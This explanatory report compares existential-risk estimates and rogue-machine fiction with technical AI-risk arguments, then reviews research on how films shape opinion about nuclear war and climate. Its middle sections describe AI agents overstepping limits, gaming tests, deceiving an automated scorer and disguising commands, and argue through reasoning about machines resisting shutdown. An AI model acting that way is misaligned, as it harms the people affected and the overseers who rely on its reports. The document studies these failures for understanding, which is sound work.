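In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance that each risk would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" about human extinction by 2100, a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe. Many of the experts specialized in one of the risks, and the superforecasters had unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. The table gives the median answers of the specialists in each risk and of the superforecasters, along with some later estimates.

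| Risk | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Specialists, 2022: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | 2024: more than 10 million deaths by 2045, 5% (specialists) and 1% (superforecasters) |
| Engineered disease | 3% | 1% | 0.01% | 2025: a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, 0.3% a year (specialists) |
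| Climate change | 0.1% | Not asked | Not asked | 2026: an extinction risk after 2100, with no figure (Lancet commission) |
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 2023: extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power, 5% (AI researchers) |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from later studies by the same institute, and the 2023 figure from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The columns measure different things, so it makes sense to compare the risks within a column but not to average across a row. In a 2024 talk, Ord said that the risk from climate change now looked lower and the risk from nuclear war higher, but he gave no new numbers.

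A commission of 37 experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a broader comparison in October 2026. According to Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, it compared 17 threats by the years of healthy life that people might lose to each by 2100, and nuclear war and malicious use of AI ranked highest. The AI category covers people who use AI to do harm, including to develop biological weapons. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, reports that the commission considers climate change an extinction risk only in later centuries.

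Specialists and superforecasters disagree much more about engineered disease than about nuclear war or AI. In 2022 the specialists' estimate was about seven times higher than the superforecasters' for nuclear war and eight times higher for AI, but a hundred times higher for engineered disease. This fits Lentzos and colleagues' argument about thin evidence, since the biological record offers little that could bring the two groups closer. Specialists may know of dangers that outsiders miss, or people who already fear a danger may be more likely to specialise in it. The participants debated for months and hardly changed their minds.

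The institute later checked some of the shorter-term forecasts from 2022 and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. On average, the specialists gave an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters a 2.3% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025. These errors are a good reason to treat the 2022 figures for AI as out of date, though they do not show that either group's extinction estimate was too low.

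## How rogue-machine stories compare with technical analyses of AI risk

A single estimate of the risk from AI covers several different disasters, and most people have seen only one of them on screen. In the usual rogue-machine story, a computer becomes conscious, develops a will of its own, comes to hate people, attacks them with robots and loses an evenly matched fight. Risk researchers reject some of these elements and accept others in a changed form. They also worry about disasters in which no machine rebels.

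### How a machine could acquire the wrong aims

Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 one morning in August 1997, and the war follows from that. Technical analyses have no such moment. As Rojas (2026), in *Forget Skynet*, explains, an AI system can be misaligned without being conscious, malicious or rebellious. Ordinary training can produce a system with aims that nobody intended in four steps:

1. Developers want something that is hard to define, such as a helpful assistant.
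2. They cannot measure it directly, so they pick something they can measure, such as a game score, a passed test or a user's approval.
3. Training strengthens whatever conduct raises that measure, whether or not anyone intended it.
4. The system finds ways to raise the measure without doing what the developers wanted. A more capable system can find more of them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a well-known example from about ten years ago. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

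An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers choose the right measure. In a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward during training, so the agent had no way to learn which one the researchers meant.

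Rojas gives the example of the instruction "Get me to the airport as quickly as possible". A human driver knows without being told not to run anyone over or cut through a playground, and Rojas thinks the main danger is an AI that does not understand people in this way. That worry was more natural before language models. They can explain why nobody should drive through a playground, but whether a system will act on what it understands is a harder question.

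### Why a machine might resist shutdown

Hinton's fear that AI systems will resist being switched off is based on an argument called instrumental convergence, which a simple calculation can illustrate. Suppose a robot earns one point for delivering coffee, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9, but this rises to 1 if it disables the switch without losing points. This gives the robot a reason to disable the switch even if it does not value its own survival, and the same would be true if it were delivering medicine. Money, computing power and secrecy also help with many goals. A capable system might therefore seek all of these without being told to, and treat people who could switch it off as obstacles.

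The argument applies only to a system that chooses actions for their expected results, can foresee a shutdown and has no strong reason to accept one. Developers can try to supply a reason, such as a penalty for touching the switch. A penalty of 0.2 points would deter the coffee robot, which stands to gain only 0.1 by disabling the switch. But if the delivery were worth ten points, the robot would gain one point by disabling the switch, and the penalty would be too small to deter it. The robot might also find a way to prevent shutdown that the penalty did not cover.

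*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposes making the machine unsure what people want. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of gaining the machine's owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing 10. Acting at once gains 2 points on average. If the machine first defers to the owner, who knows which case is real and switches it off in the bad one, the average is 6, so the machine does better by leaving the switch alone. This advantage shrinks if the owner makes mistakes, and disappears if the machine is certain of the action's value.

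Melanie Mitchell in effect challenges the first condition when she objects that a person sent for coffee does not first gather the world's resources. People have many aims and habits that limit how far they will go for any one goal, and future AI systems may too. The coffee robot example shows that resisting shutdown can follow from a harmless goal, but it does not show how often trained systems will pursue a goal so single-mindedly.

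### What Skynet and HAL want

Critics of comparisons with *The Terminator* often object that its machines hate humanity. The journalist Kelsey Piper complained in 2021 about stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) calls Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*, malevolent and points out that serious accounts of AI risk describe indifferent machines rather than hostile ones.

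A blogger writing as skluug checked the dialogue and found no such hatred. In the first film, the soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, Skynet's operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to shut it down. It responds by launching missiles at Russia, knowing that the counterattack will kill its operators. Hatred is more prominent in other stories. A machine in *The Matrix* calls humanity a plague, and the computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) keeps the last people alive to torture them.

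HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is closer still to the technical argument. It has to give the astronauts accurate information while hiding the purpose of their mission. In an early screenplay that Rojas quotes, Mission Control blames an "incompatible conflict" between HAL's programming to tell the truth and its instructions to lie. When the astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL, it treats them as a danger to the mission and starts killing them. HAL concludes that it must keep running to achieve the goal people gave it, and is too sure of its own judgement to let anyone else decide. Skynet fits less well because the audience never learns what it wants to survive for.

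The technical argument does not lead directly to extermination, however. A system with a reason to prevent shutdown could hide, copy itself or make itself too useful to turn off. If it still needed people to run its power stations, it would have a reason not to kill everyone. Researchers who expect extinction also assume that the system could replace human labour and that its goals would give it no reason to spare anyone.

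They also don't expect robot soldiers or a close contest. A capable system could instead use computer networks, money, people it had deceived or existing weapons, as the AI systems in *AI 2027* do when they release a disease. If Yudkowsky is right that a far more intelligent machine might win at once, skluug concludes, the real danger is "worse than Terminator".

### Disasters without a rebellion

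*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways people could lose control without any machine suddenly awakening. In the first, companies and governments use AI to improve whatever they can measure. Reported crime falls although actual crime may not, and people report greater satisfaction while their lives get worse. People gradually lose the ability to understand what is happening or change its direction.

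In the second scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence, because influence helps them do well at many tasks. They behave well as long as people can correct them. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other crisis causes one automated system after another to fail, and people cannot regain control. A Vox article took "influence" to mean the power to persuade. Christiano corrected this in a reply that skluug quotes, giving control of the military as a central example and saying that the scenario "really is more like Terminator".

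*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a risk that does not require any AI system to seek influence. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI can do all this more cheaply, that dependence weakens. A government that taxes AI companies rather than wages has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments that rely on oil revenue. Each step may make sense to whoever takes it, since a firm that insists on human managers may lose business to one that does not.

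A sceptic could reply that if AI systems do what their owners ask, people can ask them for help in keeping control. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that anyone who slows down to do so may lose out to competitors, even if nearly everyone would prefer a slower pace. The dispute is therefore largely about whether governments and companies can coordinate, which experiments on AI models cannot settle.

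The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates decisive AI risks, in which one overwhelming event ends or ruins humanity's prospects, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, surveillance, insecure software and economic disruption weaken institutions for years, until a moderate shock brings down a society that could once have survived it. This resembles the "boring apocalypse" described by Liu and colleagues. It also makes present harms harder to separate from future catastrophe, since they could be its cause. However, societies often recover from such troubles, and Kasirzadeh's distinction can't be used to predict which ones will accumulate.

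AI could also contribute to a disaster by obeying the people who control it. OpenAI warns that people may soon use AI with abilities like those of its own models for deliberate attacks. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group might use AI to seize a country. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse to take part. AI systems that replaced them might obey one leader without question, or have secret loyalties that someone had trained into them. A machine that disobeyed might then save the country, which is the reverse of the usual rogue-machine plot. Developers therefore face a conflict, because an AI that always obeys won't rebel but can be misused by whoever controls it.

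Some fiction has addressed these dangers. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people have come to depend on a machine that nobody can repair, and they die when it breaks down. But no image from such stories is as familiar to the public as the Terminator.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than its products have. The company had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used a shared software store as a message board, sending each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

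OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. The agents expected an automated scorer to check how they had got the answers, so they set out to deceive it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

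According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' written reasoning showed that they realised the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined in to help the group. This partly answers the question left open by Rojas's airport example, because these agents understood the limits and still crossed them. Not all of the agents crossed them, however. Some left the board, and one objected to a plan to email a real person for access.

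The harm was limited. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet as early as late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp what this meant.

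Anthropic's agents also attacked real systems, in four incidents that the company disclosed between July and September. The agents were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database. Another model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but in most reruns it continued.

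Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first concluded that the model believed this, but later withdrew that conclusion. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, Mythos 5 admitted more readily that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, cooperation between agents or attempts to avoid oversight.

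The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar experience with the same model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted harmful code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then ran simulated versions of the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

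Some cases occurred outside hacking exercises. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, and getting around limits on what they could read on real websites, some run by American government agencies. The company judged the effects minimal and the conduct much less serious than the earlier attacks. In one incident, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a model assigned to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

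Some escapes were less surprising than they sound. Fortune (2026) reports that an early version of Mythos broke out of an isolated test environment in the spring and emailed a researcher about it, but the researchers had told it to try to escape.

### Which parts of the plot hold up

The table compares the usual plot with the technical arguments and with these incidents.

| Element of the plot | In technical arguments | In the 2026 incidents |
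|---|---|---|
| The machine wakes up | Unnecessary | No sudden change; OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during training |
| It acquires a will of its own | Training can produce unintended aims, and many aims favour seeking access and resources | Agents pursued test scores, and then the aims of their group, much further than anyone intended |
| It escapes human control | Central to many accounts, absent from accounts of misuse | Agents worked around restrictions, in OpenAI's case for weeks |
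| It hates people | Unnecessary | No sign of hatred; some agents refused to take part on ethical grounds |
| It attacks with robots | Software, money or deceived people would be enough | Software and false identities |
| It loses a fair fight | Either one-sided or not a fight at all | No war, no known deaths, and people stopped the agents |

The machines' hatred of humans is probably the most misleading element of these films, because people who expect hatred from a dangerous AI may be reassured when they don't find it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. The films also don't show how faulty setups and missed warnings can contribute, as they did in that attack. But the films' basic premise, that a machine might get around human controls to pursue an aim, now has a real example.

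The incidents give mixed support to instrumental convergence. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group, which is close to what the argument predicts. But the agents did not show HAL's determination to keep running. Several crashed or ended their own runs by taking part in risky experiments for the group, and Wijk and colleagues saw other agents press them to accept such risks.

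Researchers disagree about how far this conduct is from an AI takeover. In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" there. She thinks agents could probably set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. They might then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit later models, while governments and armies came to depend on the same systems. One reader replied that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for systems that were trying very hard to complete a task.

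Anthropic considers its own incidents serious, but sees them as more severe cases of known failures rather than a new kind of misalignment. Its evidence concerns agents working alone, so it does not contradict Cotra's account of what a large group did. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make its agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. That suggests ordinary precautions can help a great deal. But Anthropic's newer models still took seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

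Much depends on whether people would notice the next incident. Kapoor and Narayanan are reassured by how visible the misbehaviour was. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had disguised one command as another, in small trials meant to fool the automated scorer. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden more if they had been trying to deceive human investigators.

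## What films and novels do to public opinion on nuclear war and climate change

A film can mislead the public or usefully warn it only by changing what viewers think, and such changes are hard to measure because people choose what they watch. In 2004, people who saw Michael Moore's documentary *Fahrenheit 9/11* had a lower opinion of President George W. Bush than people who did not. But the communication researcher Natalie Jomini Stroud (2007) pointed out that Bush's critics were more likely to see the film in the first place.

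### How researchers separate a film from its audience

One solution is a panel study, in which researchers interview the same people before and after a film comes out. They can then subtract the change among people who did not watch the film from the change among those who did, a method called difference-in-differences. The invented figures below show the share of people who had thought about nuclear war in the past week.

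| Group | Before the film | After the film | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Non-viewers | 30% | 45% | 15 points |

Subtracting the change among non-viewers from the change among viewers leaves only 5 points to credit to the film. The gap between the groups afterward was larger, at 15 points, because viewers were more interested to begin with. The subtraction also removes the effect of something else that influenced both groups.

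That something else could be the film's own publicity. If newspaper coverage of the film made non-viewers think more about nuclear war, the film also caused part of their 15-point rise. Difference-in-differences measures the added effect of watching a film, which may be much smaller than the effect of releasing it.

Researchers who have no interviews from before the film can match each viewer with non-viewers of similar age, education and politics, or give more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented in one group. These methods correct only for characteristics that the survey measured. Suppose curiosity about nuclear weapons leads people both to see a film and to support arms control. If the survey didn't ask about curiosity, researchers using these methods will mistake the effect of curiosity for an effect of the film.

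Random assignment avoids this problem because the people who watch the film and those who watch something else differ only by chance. In one experiment, Kenneth Mulligan and Philip Habel (2011) found that students who watched a film about abortion became more supportive of legal abortion, so a film can change views on policy. But participants watch because a researcher asked them to, usually answer questions right afterwards, and miss the weeks of argument that surround a major release.

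### What changed after *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the Kansas City area and the slow deaths that follow. About 100 million people watched, tens of millions more than expected. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, attributes the size of the audience partly to the controversy before the broadcast. Campaigners for a "freeze", a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over. Conservatives feared it would, and accused ABC of undermining deterrence.

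Both sides were largely wrong. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed dozens of studies of the broadcast and found that it mainly made people think more about nuclear war, an effect that faded after several weeks (Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*). In a panel study by the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, the increase was largest among less-educated viewers. People who read newspaper articles about nuclear war or discussed it with others also thought about it more.

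The film also made people more pessimistic about food, shelter, medical care, their own survival and the chance of rebuilding the country after a nuclear war. These were the subjects it dramatised. Young and politically inexperienced viewers were especially likely to say they had learned a lot from it.

Researchers found that the broadcast had essentially no effect on attitudes to arms control or defence spending, or on trust in the government's handling of war and peace. They asked national, local and student samples various questions, from minutes to months after it aired. A 1970 study of the documentary *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* had also found greater anxiety but no change in policy views.

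Fiske was not surprised. About 77% of Americans already supported a freeze if both superpowers took part, so few were left to convert, and *The Day After* did not address which policy would prevent a war. In her view, salience mostly strengthens the reaction a person already has. Overpeck describes two families, followed by a television news programme, whose responses fit this account. The Levys, who favoured deterrence, called the film propaganda. The Bartons, who favoured a freeze, saw it as a shock to complacent people. Both families thought the film opposed deterrence, and neither changed its mind.

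### The film or the fuss about it

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards, and found wider effects than opinion polls had suggested. People became more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war and had less desire to survive one. Many of the changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched the film, so the researchers concluded that the controversy around it had contributed to its impact.

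That is plausible, but the survey included no group that had missed both the film and the news. Three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva as new American missiles arrived in West Germany. Some of the gloom among non-viewers may have come from those events.

The survey also conflicts with Fiske's review. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war after the broadcast, whereas Fiske reports essentially no change. This matters to campaigners because, in the studies Fiske reviewed, antinuclear activists differed from other people mainly in thinking often about nuclear war and believing that citizens could do something to prevent it. If Schofield and Pavelchak are right, the film and its publicity encouraged people to think about nuclear war but weakened their belief that they could help prevent it.

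Even so, people in their survey, especially those who had watched, were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities. Far fewer seem to have done anything in public. Fiske reports no flood of letters or calls to the government or the networks, though some people contacted antinuclear groups, mainly for information. Overpeck reports that White House operators needed a day to count their calls. ABC received about 1,000, or one for every 100,000 viewers.

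For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. Other events had little time to affect the results in those few hours, but the study could not show whether any change lasted. They report that views on armaments and nuclear war stayed the same, but that President Reagan benefited from a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the rise in support that leaders often enjoy in a crisis, which the campaigners who had organised viewing parties probably did not want.

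Overpeck mentions two polls with similar results. One, by George Washington University and probably part of the same research, found no change in support for the freeze. The other, reported in *Time*, found that more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching, and more thought nuclear war unlikely.

The discussion that ABC showed straight after the film may help to explain the rally. It opened with an interview with the secretary of state, George Shultz, who said the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable and that preventing it had been American policy for decades. Viewers who kept watching therefore heard the government's interpretation before they had time to talk to anyone else. This is a guess, since surveys of the whole evening cannot separate the film's effect from the discussion's.

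A programme can affect attitudes more than the publicity around it. In 1987 ABC showed *Amerika*, a series about life in a Soviet-controlled United States. Silvo Lenart and Kathleen McGraw (1989) found that watching it moved several attitudes in a conservative direction among people of varied politics, while media attention affected only a few. *Amerika* had an obvious enemy, which may have made its political lesson clearer than that of *The Day After*, whose makers had cut a reference to American missiles in Europe that supporters of deterrence considered inflammatory.

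### How long the distress lasted

Before the broadcast of *The Day After*, psychiatrists and paediatricians warned that it might cause serious distress, and telephone hotlines prepared for a rush of calls, most of which never came. In *War of the Worlds Revisited*, Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) measured the moods of 37 viewers immediately before and after they watched the film. Average anxiety rose from 40.9 to 54.7 on a standard questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. Depression and hostility scores also rose.

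Nineteen of the 37 viewers answered again 72 hours later, and their anxiety had returned to about its original level. The others did not reply, and those who stayed upset may have been less willing to fill in another form. The sample was also unusual, since most viewers had responded to notices at a Unitarian church or a medical school, nearly all had some college education, and 13 were active in groups that raised awareness of nuclear war.

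The study had no control group, but Daniel and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which students watched a film about accidents in a woodworking shop. Men's anxiety scores rose by about 14 points after the workshop film and by 11 after *The Day After*. The two groups of men differed in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the figures suggest that what people feel just after a film is a poor guide to how large a danger they think it depicts. People may find it easier to imagine a severed finger than the destruction of a country. This would fit Günther Anders's view that people could not feel a fear proportionate to the bomb.

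### *Oppenheimer* in Italy

Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* (2023) is a biographical film about the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bombs. Though it isn't dystopian fiction, campaigners had much the same hopes for it as their predecessors had for *The Day After*. Etienne et al. tested these hopes in Italy, which hosts American nuclear weapons. They used surveys of 1,003 people in April 2023, before the film came out, and 1,095 people in September, soon after its release. In the second survey, 214 people had seen the film, 674 planned to see it and 207 did not plan to.

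Viewers were younger than people who had no plans to see the film (38 on average, compared with 47), more likely to have a higher education (51%, compared with 27%) and more likely to be men. The researchers used matching and weighting to make the groups more alike. Because the two surveys questioned different people, the researchers also predicted which people in the April survey would later see the film, so that they could estimate how viewers' opinions had changed since before its release.

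They found no reliable change in support for withdrawing the American weapons from Italy, for acquiring more nuclear weapons or for using them. But viewers showed more support for arms control negotiations, by 4% to 8% on a seven-point scale when the researchers used matching and weighting.

That one positive result is fragile. The researchers repeated the before-and-after comparison in 90 reasonable ways, and the rise in support was statistically significant (unlikely to arise by chance alone) in only 51. None showed a significant fall. However, a fairly modest unmeasured difference between viewers and other people, such as greater interest in world affairs, could account for the rise.

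They also compared people who planned to see *Oppenheimer* with people who did not plan to. Neither group had seen the film, so watching it could not have caused any difference between them, but about 35% of these comparisons showed a significant difference in support for arms control. Either the statistical methods had failed to remove differences that existed before the film, or publicity had influenced the people who were interested in it. Both explanations weaken the claim that watching the film changed minds.

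If the effect is real, it is consistent with a film that lets viewers draw different conclusions about nuclear weapons. A viewer who leaves thinking the weapons are terrible but deter enemies might well want governments to negotiate limits on them and still be unwilling to give up the ones stationed nearby.

### A trailer for *A House of Dynamite*

In 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, commissioned an experiment on the two-minute trailer for *A House of Dynamite*. A thousand Americans watched the trailer and another thousand watched something unrelated. Kimball gives the following results for the people who saw the trailer:

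- 44.9% said that nuclear weapons keep us safe.
- 75.6% wanted a world without nuclear weapons.
- 74.3% believed the United States should work to reduce nuclear weapons globally.
- 68.8% said that reducing nuclear risks was important to them personally.

Kimball writes that the first figure was lower than in the comparison group and the other three were higher, but he does not give the comparison group's figures. Without them, readers cannot tell whether the trailer changed opinion by 3 points or by 20. If the researchers assigned people at random, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about four points between groups of this size.

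An earlier poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation found that 47% of Americans thought their country's nuclear arsenal made it safer and 9% thought it made the country less safe. This poll cannot replace the missing figures, because it asked a different question of different people at another time. The small gap between its 47% and the trailer group's 44.9% therefore does not show that the trailer had little effect.

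NTI, the sponsor, has an interest in the result. Its *The Critical Mass Project* uses popular culture to build support for eliminating nuclear risks, and holds that policy change is "downstream from culture". It credits public demand, driven partly by popular culture, with helping to cut the world's nuclear weapons from 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000. An organisation with these aims can run a fair experiment, but it has more reason to publicise encouraging figures than disappointing ones.

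Kimball expects the whole film to affect people more strongly than the trailer. It might, but it also gives viewers more material for drawing their own conclusions, and Just Security points out that some may decide the country needs a better missile shield. Around the film's release, Google searches for the American interceptor system that fails in it reached their highest level in at least five years. Searches on nuclear subjects soon fell. Searches for "nuclear weapons" had reached their highest level in at least five years earlier in 2025, when the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites, which suggests that real events can attract more attention than a successful film.

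### *The Day After Tomorrow* and its audiences

Studies of climate films have also found strong reactions, but it is similarly unclear whether the films caused them. Anthony Leiserowitz (2004) surveyed 529 US adults after *The Day After Tomorrow* was released. He found that 83% of those who had seen it were somewhat or very worried about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. Viewers also said they were more willing to act. Leiserowitz adjusted for differences such as age and politics, but people who already worried about the climate may still have been more likely to see the film.

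Leiserowitz found no shift in American opinion as a whole, because only about a tenth of American adults saw the film in cinemas. Even if the film caused the entire 11-point gap in worry between viewers and non-viewers, it would have raised national worry by only about one point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. It could have reached more people through the news, since by Leiserowitz's count it received more than ten times as much coverage as the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

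In Britain, Thomas Lowe, Katrina Brown and colleagues (2006) found that cinema audiences were more worried about climate change after the film than before it, and many said they wanted to do something about it. Yet audiences also thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely after seeing the film. In Germany, Fritz Reusswig, Julia Schwarzkopf and Philipp Pohlenz (2004) similarly found that fewer people thought climate change likely after the film than before it.

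The availability heuristic predicts the opposite, because a vivid film should make a disaster easier to imagine and so make it seem more probable. Lowe and colleagues found that viewers had trouble telling the film's science from its fiction. Some may have realised that people do not freeze solid in seconds and become more sceptical about the real dangers too. If so, an exaggerated story can make people more anxious about a subject while making its worst outcomes seem less believable.

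This counts against the simplest form of Yudkowsky's complaint that people treat films as evidence. The nuclear studies do not clearly support it either. Fiske found essentially no change in how likely people thought nuclear war was after *The Day After*, although Schofield and Pavelchak reported that such estimates did change. But each of these studies tested a single film, and they cannot show how decades of similar stories have affected people's sense of what is likely, because almost nobody has grown up without such stories.

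### Climate films and behaviour

*The Age of Stupid* (2009) combines documentary footage with a story set in 2055, in which an archivist in a ruined world asks why people did not stop climate change when they could. Rachel Howell (2011) surveyed British viewers before the film, immediately afterwards and 10 to 14 weeks later. The film increased their concern, their motivation to act and their sense that they could make a difference, but none of these increases lasted until the final survey. However, some viewers reported changing their behaviour, for example by using less energy.

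These viewers were far from typical. Before they saw the film, they were already very concerned about climate change, knew how to reduce their emissions and were often in touch with campaign groups. The film may have prompted them to do things they had been meaning to do, but that is little evidence of how it would affect someone indifferent to the subject. Viewers also named obstacles that no film could remove. Renters, for instance, had few ways to make their homes more energy-efficient.

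Self-reports are another weakness, because people may exaggerate their good deeds. Grant Jacobsen (2011) avoided this by looking at actual purchases of carbon offsets, payments that fund cuts in emissions elsewhere, after the release of Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006). In places near a cinema that showed the film, purchases rose by about 50% relative to other places over the next two months, but there was little sign that the increase lasted. Few people bought offsets, so even a 50% rise involved a small number of households.

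### Experiments with climate stories and messages of doom

Readers of climate novels are also self-selected. Matthew Schneider-Mayerson (2018) surveyed 161 American readers of climate fiction and found that they were younger, more liberal and more concerned about climate change than people who did not read it.

In a later experiment, Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned people to read a short story about either climate change or an unrelated subject. One of the climate stories was Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", set in an American Southwest where drought has made water scarce enough to fight over. Immediately afterwards, those who had read about climate change scored slightly higher on several beliefs and attitudes about global warming. A month later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

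This experiment is some of the best evidence that dystopian fiction itself can change opinion, because the readers did not choose the stories and publicity played no part. It probably understates the effect of a favourite novel, since a short story takes minutes to read and a novel may occupy someone for weeks. On the other hand, the stories were also assigned to people who would never choose to read climate fiction.

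A much larger experiment tested messages of doom without a plot. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) recruited 59,440 people in 63 countries and compared 11 brief ways of encouraging action on climate change. One of them presented alarming facts about its consequences in order to provoke negative emotions. The results depended heavily on what the researchers measured:

- **Sharing information.** The alarming message worked best of the 11, increasing people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%.
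- **Support for policies.** The most effective method was to have people write a letter to someone in a future generation, which raised support by only 2.6%.
- **Effort.** People could have trees planted by working through a tedious number-checking task. None of the 11 methods increased the number of trees, and several reduced it.

A frightening message can therefore spread widely without persuading people to do much. That is useful if the aim is to draw attention to the issue, but a campaign that measured its success by shares would overestimate it. The experiment tested written facts without characters or a story, so it is better evidence about fear than about narrative persuasion.

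### Why attention rises more than support for policies

Stories about both nuclear war and climate change tend to increase attention and worry for days or weeks, but have smaller and less reliable effects on what people want governments to do. One likely reason is that views on policy depend on things a film does not alter, such as a person's values, friends and political party. Another is that a film can make a disaster frightening without favouring a particular remedy. *Amerika* and the film about abortion did change political attitudes, perhaps because they offered viewers a clearer side to take, but two examples are too few to establish this.

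A small, short-lived effect could still matter if it comes at the right moment. A film released a week before a parliamentary vote does not have to keep the issue on people's minds for months to influence the vote.

Surveys can also miss the few people whom fiction leads to activism, such as Helen Caldicott. If *The Day After* had turned one in 10,000 of its 100 million viewers into a committed campaigner, it would have produced 10,000 campaigners, yet a random survey of 1,000 viewers would have had about a 90% chance of including none of them. To find such people, researchers would have to ask campaigners what led them to activism, then check their recollections against letters, diaries or membership records from the time.

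## What AI stories and warnings do to public opinion and to concern about other harms

The influence of runaway-machine stories is hard to measure because almost everyone knows them. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Even they are a poor comparison group, because people pick up the plots from jokes and conversation. One student told Vicsek and Pinter in an interview, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

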